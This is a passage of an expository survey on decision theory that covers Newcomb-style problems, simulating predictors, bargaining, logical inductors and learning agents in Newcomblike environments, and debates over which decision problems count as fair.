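| A names 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player who expects the other to name 2 does best by naming 1, so the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma, despite the post's title. Commenters compared it to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. One said that a rock on the gas pedal can beat any intelligent opponent.

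The prediction does not have to be perfect. In the full game, suppose the agent foresees the human's number with probability p and otherwise writes 5. The human gets 9p on average by writing 9 and 5 by writing 5, so 9 is better if p is above 5/9.

The agent might do better by choosing a policy before simulating the human, as UDT is supposed to do, but the best policy depends on the human.

| Agent's policy | Agent's payoff if the human works out the policy and responds to it | Agent's payoff if the human writes 9 regardless |
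|---|---|---|
| Write whatever brings the total to 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Always write 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Always write 9 | 9 | 0 |

If both players insist on 9, neither gets anything. Programs that reason about each other don't determine the division either. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several reasonable outcomes, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot face a new bargaining problem over which outcome to prove. When simulation-based programs share random numbers, any division that gives both players something can be an equilibrium, whether 5 and 5 or 9 and 1.

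### What Agent Simulates Predictor leaves out

Drescher reportedly devised Agent Simulates Predictor to capture the difficulty in this kind of bargaining, much as Newcomb's problem captures the difficulty in the twins' dilemma. The weak predictor plays the human's role. The human writes 9 because the agent will simulate this and give in, and the predictor leaves the box empty because the agent will simulate this and take both boxes. In both cases the agent treats what it has calculated as fixed and chooses its best response, which earns it $1 in the bargaining game and $1,000 in Agent Simulates Predictor.

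However, the predictor has no payoff of its own, which removes most of the difficulty of bargaining. The human gains by leaving the agent with less, while the predictor loses nothing if the agent gets the million. The human might also lower a greedy demand on realising that the agent would rather get nothing than accept $1. The predictor can't be deterred this way because it only follows its rule.

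In the decision-tree version of Agent Simulates Predictor, the best policy under nearly every rule the predictor might follow is to take one box regardless of the prediction. The bargaining game has no comparable policy, since insisting on 5 is better against some humans and giving in is better against others. A theory could therefore solve Agent Simulates Predictor without settling how to respond to the human who writes 9.

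### Paying to simulate

In the bargaining story, the agent simulates the human by default. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, simulation is optional, and only one of the two players can do it. Simulating lowers that player's payoff by a fixed amount c. The player learns exactly what the other will do, including the result of any random choice, and then plays the best response. The other player doesn't find out whether a simulation took place.

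Their main example is a trust game between Alice, who has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble, which offers an AI assistant to manage the money. If Alice trusts Bobble and the assistant cooperates, each side earns $25,000. If the assistant defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If Alice walks out, nothing changes. Without simulation, Bobble would defect if Alice trusted it, so she walks out.

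Now suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant, and will trust Bobble only if the assistant cooperates in the simulation. She cannot simulate every time in equilibrium. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly. But if she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium with simulation, both players randomise. Let d be the probability that Bobble defects and s the probability that Alice simulates. She trusts blindly the rest of the time. In thousands of dollars:

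- Blind trust is worth 25(1 − d) − 100d to Alice, and simulating is worth 25(1 − d) − 7. These are equal when d = 7/100.
- Cooperating is worth 25 to Bobble, and defecting is worth 150(1 − s), because it succeeds only if Alice doesn't simulate. These are equal when s = 5/6.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000, so both are better off than if she walked out. The same calculation works for other prices.

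| Price of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% of the time | 5/6 of the time | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |

As the price of simulating falls, Bobble defects less often, but Alice simulates at the same rate. That rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between its two options, and the price doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs. Above $20,000, simulating is never worthwhile and Alice walks out. She may also walk out at lower prices, because at every price above zero there is an equilibrium in which she expects Bobble to defect and walks out without simulating.

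Kovařík and colleagues study a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle. They prove that simulation makes an equilibrium possible that is better for both players, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. In other games, simulation can harm the player who simulates. In the following example, the row player can simulate the column player.

| | Left | Right |
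|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, which is better whatever the row player does. The row player then chooses Down and gets 2. But if the column player expects the row player to simulate, it can choose Right, knowing that the row player will respond with Up. The column player then gets 2 and the row player only 1. Free simulation adds this outcome as a second equilibrium, and if someone pays the row player to simulate, this outcome becomes the only equilibrium. The column player benefits from being simulated, as does the human who writes 9.

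An unstated assumption of the bargaining story is that the agent is sure to simulate and give in. Only then can the human count on getting 9. If the agent would write 5 without simulating, a human who writes 9 gets nothing. Both players writing 5 is an equilibrium of the original game, and it remains one when simulation is available at any price of zero or more. The same is true of any equilibrium in which neither player randomises, because a player who already knows what the other will do gains nothing by simulating.

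Simulation sometimes harms both players. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two people who could start a profitable business together. One of them would then protect the earnings with a four-letter password. If the other could easily simulate how that person chooses the password, they could steal the money. The first person expects this and refuses to start the business. The model assumes that the simulated program is the one that will actually run, and that it cannot detect the simulation.

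Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, Alice has her own money at stake and has to decide whether a prediction is worth its price. But this model doesn't test CDT against EDT either, because Bobble's instructions cause the assistant's behavior in the simulation and so causally affect Alice's decision.

### Predicting probabilities instead of actions

Alice's gains depend on the simulation revealing the assistant's exact action. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) consider what happens if the simulation reveals only the probability of each action. In their version of the trust game, Alice and Bob each earn $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates, and Alice loses $100,000 to Bob if it defects. Simulating the robot costs $2,000.

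Bob could submit a robot that always cooperates, but he does better with one that cooperates slightly less often. If the robot cooperates with probability q, trusting it is worth 20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100 to Alice, in thousands of dollars. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust the robot even if q is only just above 5/6, so Bob lowers q almost to 5/6. Alice's profit is then too small to cover the $2,000 cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate. Without simulation she walks out, so the ability to simulate no longer helps either of them.

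Partial trust helps here too. Suppose Alice has another option that earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000, which goes to Bob, if it defects. This option is worth 35q − 25 to her, which is more than full trust when q is below 15/17, or about 88%. Bob earns much more from full trust, so he has a reason to keep q at 88%. Full trust is then worth about $5,900 to Alice, enough to cover the cost of simulating. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits this robot but occasionally submits one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes chooses partial trust without simulating. Both of them make a profit if simulation is cheap enough.

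## Repeated cases in which the predictor learns or consults the agent's policy

Newcomb's story stipulates that the predictor is reliable and that the agent knows this, but doesn't explain how either came about. If the agent faces the boxes repeatedly, the predictor can become reliable by learning from past choices, and the agent can learn how reliable it is from its record so far. In other formal versions the predictor doesn't have to learn, because the environment has access to the agent's current probability of choosing each act.

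### A predictor that learns

A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It works like a market in which each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price on day n is the statement's probability on that day. Roughly, a procedure is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose an agent one-boxes on nearly every round, but the price of "the agent one-boxes on round n" stays at 50 cents. A trader who kept buying these shares would profit without limit, so the price has to rise towards $1.

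In the repeated form of Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent on round n can run the inductor for n days, while the predictor can run it for only g(n) days, a smaller number. The agent can therefore calculate exactly what the predictor will do. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) suggests two rules for the box. The predictor can fill it if the probability it assigns to one-boxing is at least 95%, or it can put in an amount proportional to that probability. As in Drescher's story, the two parties differ only in computing power. Neither needs stronger axioms than the other, because an inductor with enough computing power learns to trust stronger proof systems.

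Inductors can extrapolate from patterns, so if the agent keeps to one policy, the predictor eventually learns it, however the agent's code is written. A slow program that always one-boxes can miss out on the million with the limited predictor, but here it would lose money only in the early rounds. The predictor is accurate only in the long run, though, and may be wrong on any particular round.

### Why a learning agent may still two-box

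The agent also has to learn from the record. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that uses an inductor to estimate the payoff of each act and takes the act with the highest estimate. Such an agent may never learn the payoff of an act it doesn't take. A wealthy trader can bet that this act is worthless, on condition that the agent takes it. If the agent never does, the bets are void and the trader loses nothing. This is the market counterpart of a spurious proof. The usual remedy is again exploration, which gives the agent a small chance of acting at random.

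Exploration goes wrong in Newcomb's problem, however, much as independent random numbers did in the world program. Suppose the opaque box contains $1,000,000 × p, where p is the predictor's probability that the agent will one-box. The predictor can't foresee which rounds will be exploratory, so p doesn't depend on what the agent does when it explores. In exploratory rounds, two-boxing therefore always earns $1,000 more than one-boxing would, and the agent learns to two-box whenever it isn't exploring. If exploration makes it one-box on 1% of rounds, p falls to 0.01 and the agent averages $10,990 a round, whereas an agent that one-boxed on 99% of rounds would average $990,010.

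Another kind of learner might never settle on one action. Suppose the agent acts on whichever hypothesis predicts the highest payoff among those that fit the record. While it is two-boxing, it acts on the hypothesis that one-boxing would fill the box. Once it one-boxes and finds the box full, the hypothesis that the box will stay full whatever it does predicts $1,000 more, so it goes back to two-boxing.

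### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory is one response. As *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes it, the agent has a finite list of strategies and a finite list of "embedders". An embedder is a decision problem with an empty slot for the agent: put an agent in the slot and it returns a payoff. On each round, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It keeps only the embedders that give the payoff it really expects when it puts itself in the slot.
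2. For each of these, it finds the strategy that would do best in the slot.
3. It picks the embedder that promises the most and plays the corresponding strategy.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the intended embedder puts the same strategy into both the choice and the prediction. "Always one-box" then earns $1,000,000 and "always two-box" earns $1,000, so an agent that uses this embedder one-boxes without needing to explore.

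The result depends on which embedders are on the list. Another embedder could put the strategy only into the choice, while the predictor still forecasts the agent itself. When the strategy is the agent itself, the two embedders are identical, so both pass step 1. The new one assigns two-boxing a payoff of 1,000,000 × p + 1,000, which is more than $1,000,000 when p is above 0.999. The agent then two-boxes whenever p is above 0.999 and one-boxes whenever it is below, so p stays close to that value. The agent averages about $999,000 a round but never settles on an act. The writeup describes a similar failure to settle in a game of Chicken.

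It lists other limits of the agent, which optimises each choice separately and can't plan sequences of choices. The agent also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. If the list of embedders were infinite, the agent's optimism could ruin it. However often a button had given it an electric shock, some embedder would still imply that the next press would start a run of rewards.

An earlier post, *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, argued that two such agents would crash into each other in Chicken, because each would adopt an embedder in which the other sees it driving straight ahead and swerves. It suggested a stricter test in step 1, but said this might just bring back the ordinary learner, which two-boxes. The later writeup replies that repeated crashes would show the embedder to be wrong, so the agents would drop it. But it finds that the theory's original proof of optimality fails. In the counterexample,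 the agent has to make the same move as an opponent who uses the same probabilities. Sticking to either move would succeed every time, but the original algorithm chooses each with equal probability and succeeds half the time. The writeup offers a replacement theorem only as a conjecture, which its author suspects is false.

### Policy selection

Demski's own response resembles Nesov's suggestion that the agent decide before simulating. The agent runs the inductor for only f(n) days, where f(n) is much smaller than n, such as log n. It uses these early probabilities to choose a policy, a program that takes the later probabilities as input and returns an act. It then runs the inductor for the full n days and applies the policy.

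If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor has time to work out the agent's policy. Exploration now gives useful information, because the agent explores by choosing a policy at random and the predictor can foresee the result. The box is empty when the agent tries a two-boxing policy and full when it tries a one-boxing policy. If the money in the box is proportional to the predictor's probability that the agent will one-box, the agent learns to one-box every time. If the predictor instead fills the box only when that probability is above 95%, the best policy is to one-box just over 95% of the time, which earns about $1,000,050 a round.

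Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it offers no principle for choosing f. If f grows too fast, the agent learns the prediction before it chooses a policy, and if f grows too slowly, the agent chooses policies with very crude beliefs for a long time. No single f is slow enough for every predictor. Richard Ngo suggested in a comment that an even shorter run of the inductor could decide how to use the early probabilities. Martín Soto replied that this only moves the trade-off, since the first stage would then have even less information.

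Policy selection also appears to fail in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. If it crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. If the agent can prove that crossing yields 0, it crosses only when exploring, so crossing does yield 0. The agent can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing yields 0. It therefore stays where it is, however slowly f grows. The researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the proof would work if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth favoured crossing. Demski replied that this trader would lose everything once the proof appeared, but agreed that the argument needed more checking.

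### Environments that look up the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that learns from rewards by trial and error. In a Markov decision process, the reward and the next state depend only on the current state, the agent's act and chance. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend on the agent's policy, so the model doesn't need a predictor that learns the policy.

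Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state and small prizes. Let q be the agent's probability of one-boxing, which is also the probability that the opaque box is full.

| | Box full (probability q) | Box empty (probability 1 − q) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 0 | 10q |
| Two-boxing | 15 | 5 | 10q + 5 |

For any fixed policy, two-boxing gives 5 more reward than one-boxing. But if the policy one-boxes with probability q, its expected reward is q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q, so the best policy is to always one-box, for a reward of 10.

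Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each act, update these estimates after each round and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's estimates are accurate in the long run and it settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every act it gives a positive probability is the best one available, given how the environment responds to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box for certain, which gives a reward of 5. A learner that stops exploring can get stuck on one-boxing, but only because it hasn't learned that two-boxing would give a higher reward.

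A small change in the predictor reverses this result. Bell and colleagues note that the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process if the predictor forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. If the predictor is accurate enough, rounds in which the agent one-boxes then pay more on average, as in EDT's calculation, and the same learner one-boxes. The learned policy depends on whether the predictor foresees each exploratory act or only knows how often the agent explores.

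Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to one of two cities, and the agent dies if it chooses the same one. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An "epsilon-greedy" learner takes the act with the highest estimated value, except when it occasionally explores. It never mixes its acts equally, so it can't converge. A "softmax" learner, which gives acts with higher estimates higher probabilities and favors them more strongly over time, can converge.

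Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They ran each of several sharpening schedules between 20,000 and 510,000 times and checked the estimates after 5,000 rounds. The learners reliably converged if the sharpening was slow enough. Convergence seems to fail in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win pays 1, a loss costs 10 and the opponent uses the agent's own probabilities. Each type of learner kept switching between moves in all five of its runs, but Bell and colleagues have not proved that this goes on forever.

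### Environments that simulate the agent

A Newcomblike decision process looks up only the agent's current policy. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) use "extended environments" in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. Alexander and Pedersen (2021) explain in *Pseudo-visibility* that these environments can also query what the agent would do after any training, including training it never received. Formally, the environment takes as input both the agent itself and the history of observations, rewards and acts. In practice, it receives code for making untrained copies of the agent, which it can train and test in any way. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues remark that one-boxing is clearly optimal once Newcomb's problem is formalised in either framework.

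One of their examples, Tempting Button, resembles the transparent variant. On a quarter of the rounds the agent sees a button, and gets 1 for pressing it or −1 for leaving it. On the other rounds there is no button, and the agent gets −1 if it would have pressed one and 1 if it wouldn't. An agent that always presses averages −0.5 a round and one that never presses averages 0.5, even though pressing a visible button gives a higher reward on that round. Four standard learning algorithms each played 100,000 rounds, with five repetitions.

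| Algorithm | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |

All four did worse than an agent that never presses the button. They had no way to tell that their rewards on rounds without a button depended on what they would do on rounds with one.

Alexander and colleagues also tried a modification called a reality check, in which the agent tests whether its past acts are the ones it would really have chosen. If they aren't, it repeats its first act forever. This never changes what the agent does in reality, but it makes the environment easier to learn by making the agent's behaviour trivially simple in simulations of pasts it would never have produced. They tested the modification on a pole-balancing task with added penalties based on what the agent would have done with different past rewards or a different learning rate. In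 ten runs of 10,000 episodes each, it clearly improved both algorithms. The reality check makes the agent easier to simulate but doesn't help it reason about a predictor.

Value-based learners two-box because they assign values to acts. Bell and colleagues point out that a learner could instead estimate the value of whole policies, but leave open how practical this would be. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a learner for small problems that considers a set of hypotheses but does not assign probabilities to all of them. The learner maximises its expected payoff under the worst hypothesis, and chooses the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem.

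### One-boxing as an investment

If the predictor learns from past choices, the agent can influence later predictions. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever the agent one-boxed on the previous round. One-boxing then costs $1,000 now and brings $1,000,000 on the next round. If a dollar on the next round is worth γ dollars to the agent now, one-boxing is better if γ is above 0.001. CDT recommends it too, because the effect is causal, so this version doesn't distinguish CDT from its rivals. If the predictor takes D rounds to respond, γᴰ must be above 0.001. With γ = 0.99, one-boxing is better for delays of up to 687 rounds.

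The formal versions above mostly exclude this motive. In Demski's version, the agent on round n cares only about the payoff of round n, and the sequence only gives both parties something to learn from. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the learner gives later rounds no weight. These versions keep the conflict between the theories, but they aren't really about an agent that wants to do well over many rounds. A value-based learner that remembered its last choice and cared about the next round could learn to one-box against the predictor that copies the previous round.

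### Heavy discounting and the last round

An agent that cares very little about later rounds has no reason to one-box now to get favorable predictions later, and some researchers conclude that it should two-box. If the first prediction is fixed or random, two-boxing on every round gives such an agent more of what it wants than one-boxing on any round would. It would gladly commit to one-boxing on later rounds if the predictor could see the commitment, but without one, it loses nothing it values by two-boxing.

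Others accept that impatience can justify two-boxing when the first prediction is fixed, but not when the predictor can study the agent's code before the first round, because an agent that predictably one-boxed would then get more even on that round. The reply is that an agent with much more computing power than the predictor could work out any forecast and do the opposite, so it makes little sense to assume that the predictor will be right at the start. But an agent that can make itself unpredictable doesn't have to, and here it would gain nothing by doing so.

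There is also a dispute about how the agent could know that the first prediction will be accurate. If it learned this by meeting many predictors in turn, it would also have learned that one-boxing leads to full boxes. An agent that starts out ignorant also has to care about the future to have time to learn, so extreme impatience is an odd test for a learner.

A known last round raises the same problem even without discounting. The agent's choice on that round can't affect any later prediction, so CDT two-boxes. If the predictor can foresee this, it leaves the last box empty whatever the agent did before. The agent then has no reason to one-box on the second-to-last round, and the same argument works back to the first. The argument fails if the predictor copies the agent's previous choice. The agent should then one-box on every round except the last, when it two-boxes and collects $1,001,000.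 So a finite series brings back the original dispute only if the predictor reasons about the agent's future choices rather than just extrapolating from past ones.

One proposal for such a predictor reuses the step limit. On each round, the predictor simulates the agent from the agent's current state, and succeeds if the agent runs no program that takes too many steps for the predictor to follow. Over many rounds, the agent can learn that one-boxing without long calculations leads to a full box, even if it doesn't know why. An agent that meets such a predictor only once would have to learn this another way, perhaps by spending the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind. It might then discover that deciding early works better, but possibly too late for the predictor's simulation to include the discovery.

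## How the cases are used to rank decision theories

A theory can do better than its rivals on a problem because it recommends good choices, or because someone designed the problem to favour it. If a predictor pays only agents who pick the alphabetically first act, then agents who follow the rule "pick the alphabetically first act" do best, but nobody takes this as evidence for the rule. So people who compare decision theories by their payoffs first ask whether the problem is fair.

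Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can do best on every problem. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They think FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT on all fair problems, and they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair one in which it does worse.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, doubts that this criterion is neutral. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he asks what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better. A causal decision theorist can object that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. Defining fairness so that Newcomb's problem counts as fair therefore already favors one side of the dispute.

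### Same act, same payoff

One way to make the criterion exact is to require that any two agents who perform the same act get the same payoff. Newcomb's problem meets this requirement when it is a program that calls the agent's code, since the program uses only the agent's output. But some problems that look rigged meet it too. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives a version of one devised by the forum user drnickbone. For any decision theory T, a predictor works out which of two boxes a follower of T would take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is also pretty, which makes it worth an extra $10. A follower of T knows that it will find no money in whichever box it takes, so it takes the pretty one. Followers of other theories can work this out, take the plain box and get $1,000. The problem meets the requirement because any two agents who take the same box get the same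 payoff, even though a follower of T can never get the $1,000.

A learning agent has similar trouble if the predictor foresees its choice on every round. If the agent compares what each box would have paid in the past, it ends up taking the pretty box about 50.5% of the time. At that rate, always taking either box would have earned $505 a round. The agent averages about $5.05, because it never finds any money and gets the $10 on only about half the rounds.

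Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same difficulty in a footnote. Someone could keep a copy of an FDT agent and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. They suggest comparing FDT's result in this problem with CDT's result in a version where the copy is a CDT agent, but they know of no general way to turn a problem aimed at one theory into a matching problem aimed at another.

Provability logic, a simplified language for reasoning about what PA can prove, makes drnickbone's point exact. Every decision theory expressible in a standard way in this language fails on some problem that provably passes the same-act test, while a simple rival succeeds. UDT still has a weaker guarantee. For each problem that provably passes the test, UDT makes the best choice if it can also use a suitable finite set of true axioms. In the rigged problem, the strengthened agent can prove which act the original agent performs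 and do the opposite, which works because the predictor still predicts the original agent.

The writeup also tries a different definition, which calls a problem "regret-free" if an agent that optimises for that problem does at least as well there as it would by optimising for any other. This excludes drnickbone's problem but admits a version in which the predictor targets whoever is choosing, so that every theory gets $0 or $10. However, it still allows problems in which some other theory does systematically worse than this kind of agent. Defining fairness separately for each agent would remove those cases, but then an ordinary game could count as unfair to a very simple agent.

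### Is Agent Simulates Predictor fair?

LessWrong contributor Chris Leong accepted that Newcomb's problem is fair because the payoff depends only on the agent's decision. He pointed out that this defence doesn't apply to Agent Simulates Predictor, where the payoff also depends on how hard the agent is to predict. If two agents both take one box, the simpler one may get $1,000,000 and the more complicated one nothing. Leong thought the problem might be worth studying even if it was unfair, and he asked whether we should expect a good decision theory to get the best result in it.

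Slepnev replied that he had defined three classes of fair problem, which are essentially equivalent:

- decision trees with one player
- world programs and agents with a halting oracle
- problems written as formulas of provability logic

Agent Simulates Predictor doesn't translate into any of the three, none of which represents the limited computing power of ordinary programs. He agreed that the problem seems unfair in spirit. He had found no suitable class for programs without oracles and left the question open.

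Provability logic also shows how prediction can prevent any one theory from being best. Imagine two worlds in which an agent chooses between act 1 and act 2. The first world pays if PA proves that the agent chooses act 1, and the second pays if PA proves that it chooses act 2. An agent that always chooses act 1 wins in the first world, and one that always chooses act 2 wins in the second. But consider an agent whose choice depends only on what PA proves about the payoffs:

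1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement about both worlds, so the agent would act the same way in each. PA can prove this implication.
2. To win in both worlds, the agent needs PA to prove that it chooses act 1 in the first and act 2 in the second.
3. PA would then prove that the agent acts differently in the two worlds, and therefore that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA can do this only if it is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the agent loses in at least one world.

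An ordinary program could win in both worlds by checking the text of the world program and returning the right answer for each. PA can verify such a check. The result therefore applies to agents that know a world only through what they can prove about its payoffs.

Leong suspected that doing well on problems like Agent Simulates Predictor would mean doing badly on others. Another participant suggested a theory that identifies the kind of problem it faces and applies whichever theory suits it. On this view, we should look for the best trade-offs across the problems an agent will actually meet, and a class of fair problems is of little use. The program that checks the text is a small example of such a theory. The proposal is difficult to apply when the agent must simulate the predictor to identify the kind of problem it faces, as in the encrypted problem that a commenter put to Mennen.

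Agent Simulates Predictor can also count as fair if it is repeated, since only the agent's policy matters once the predictor has learned it. But repetition doesn't make any single round fair, only the series as a whole.

Wei Dai proposed a looser standard, under which a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real problem. Agent Simulates Predictor qualifies because it is meant to capture a difficulty in bargaining. Someone else thought a predictor that never errs is unfair only in that nobody will ever meet one. Impossible demands, by contrast, do occur in real life.

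One sceptic about the problem joked that a "predictor" could be a program with the single line "return DEFECT" and a comment explaining that it defects only because it knows the other player will. The comment has no effect on what the program does. This objection has some force against the predictor that runs the agent for N steps, because it gives the same answer whenever an agent takes longer than that, whatever the agent goes on to do. Another participant replied by asking what else a predictor could do with an agent that can manipulate it. If it tried to influence the agent in return, it would become a player with aims of its own, so giving up may be the response that best fits a predictor. Unlike the one-line program, the N-step predictor does respond to the choices of agents that finish within N steps.

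### Three ways of keeping score

People who agree that Newcomb's problem is fair can still disagree about what to count when scoring decision theories on it. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, three natural scores are as follows.

| Score | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Theories that come out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff that followers receive | $990,000 | $11,000 | EDT, UDT, FDT |
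| Expected payoff of the policy before the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 | EDT, UDT, FDT |
| What the act adds, with the contents of the box held fixed | $0 | $1,000 | CDT |

The choice of score determines the ranking here. UDT is designed to maximise the second score and CDT the third, so it is circular to defend either theory with the score it is designed to maximise. The first score looks more neutral, since anyone can check it by counting the money.

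Causal decision theorists reply that the followers of different theories did not have the same opportunities. David Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, says that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". Schwarz illustrates the point in a 2021 blog post with an imaginary dinner for decision theorists. People with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while EDT's supporters choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but this is no evidence for CDT.

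The dinner is closer to the alphabet problem than to Newcomb's, because the host responds to which theory the guests endorse. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that Newcomb's predictor offers the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons. But this doesn't answer Lewis's point, which is about the moment of choice, when a two-boxer usually faces an empty box, regardless of why it is empty.

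Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, accepts this kind of reply and distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. He then constructs a different problem in which, he argues, the appeal to riches is sound and counts against EDT. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer concludes that rational people stand out by the wealth they create in the long run rather than the wealth they end up with. This measure is a refined version of the third score.

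The reply about opportunities is harder to use in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares bring against CDT. In their version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. Death foresees everything the agent does, including the output of any pseudorandom number generator. On one refined form of CDT, the agent settles on a 50.05% probability of staying, but compares the cities as if Death's location did not depend on its choice:

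- staying: 0.4995 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $500,500
- fleeing: 0.5005 × 1,000,000 = $500,500

Someone now offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can't foresee how it will land, so using it would give the agent a real 50% chance of survival. The agent calculates that the coin is also worth $500,500 and declines to buy it, although it knows that it will certainly die without the coin. Every agent gets the same offer, so a CDT agent can't complain that others had better options. Schwarz answers that most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT goes wrong in cases like this.

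### Whom to average over

The first score also depends on which of a theory's followers one counts. In a blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret and cost the agent $1,000,000 unless the agent pays $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she always recognises agents who would pay, but wrongly predicts that 9 in 10,000 refusers will pay.

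| Average loss | Agents who would pay | Agents who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Among all agents | $1,000 | $900 |
| Among agents she has blackmailed | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

FDT recommends refusing to pay, even when the agent already has the blackmail letter, as long as the error rate is below 0.1%. CDT and EDT recommend paying. Schwarz prefers the comparison in the second row. He would judge theories by how well they do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, but grants that he can't prove it is the right one.

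In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between several meanings of "utility achieved". At different points they seem to mean what an agent gets over its lifetime, the average over repetitions of one problem, or what the agent would have received in situations other than its own. He thinks they are mostly asking which decision procedure it would be best to have, whereas CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are right. Similarly, in chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate and ignores advice such as "don't get your queen out too early" will probably lose.

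The best decision procedure to have also depends on the world. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, it would be better to follow any other theory. A 2026 essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, gives the similar example of a government that tortures anyone who believes in FDT. One reply was that such a world is possible for every theory, which is why FDT's defenders restrict their claim to fair problems. MacAskill considers that restriction weak as long as nobody can define which problems are fair. He prefers to apply CDT separately to acts and dispositions, so it can be right to become someone who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas even though each act of defecting is also right.

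Abram Demski answered in comments on the essay that the intended score is expected payoff according to the prior probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill had objected that this ignores what people learn. Suppose someone's prior is that they prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but after tasting both they prefer hummus. The prior seems to favour the avocado sandwich. Demski replied that the score applies to policies, and the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like" does better by the prior than "always choose avocado". Updating on evidence is usually part of the best policy, except in cases like transparent Newcomb, where a predictor responds to what the agent would do with the evidence. He added that CDT and EDT agents who could choose a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT, whereas FDT agents would choose to keep FDT.

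### The theories as operations on one graph

The mechanised causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues show what each theory holds fixed when it calculates a payoff. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision rule, R, gives the probability of each act for every observation the agent might make. R influences both the decision D and the prediction P, which together determine the payoff U.

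Let O stand for what the agent has observed, and let "do" mean setting a variable from outside, which cuts the arrows leading into it. The theories then evaluate an act d or a rule r as follows:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, O]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), O]
- FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees the prediction's result before choosing, so the graph has an extra arrow from P to D. EDT conditions on P as well as D, so the decision gives no further information about the prediction. Only its direct effect on the payoff matters, and this favours taking both boxes. CDT reaches the same answer by setting D. FDT does not condition on the observation, and setting R still changes P, so FDT compares what each whole rule would earn and leaves the $1,000.

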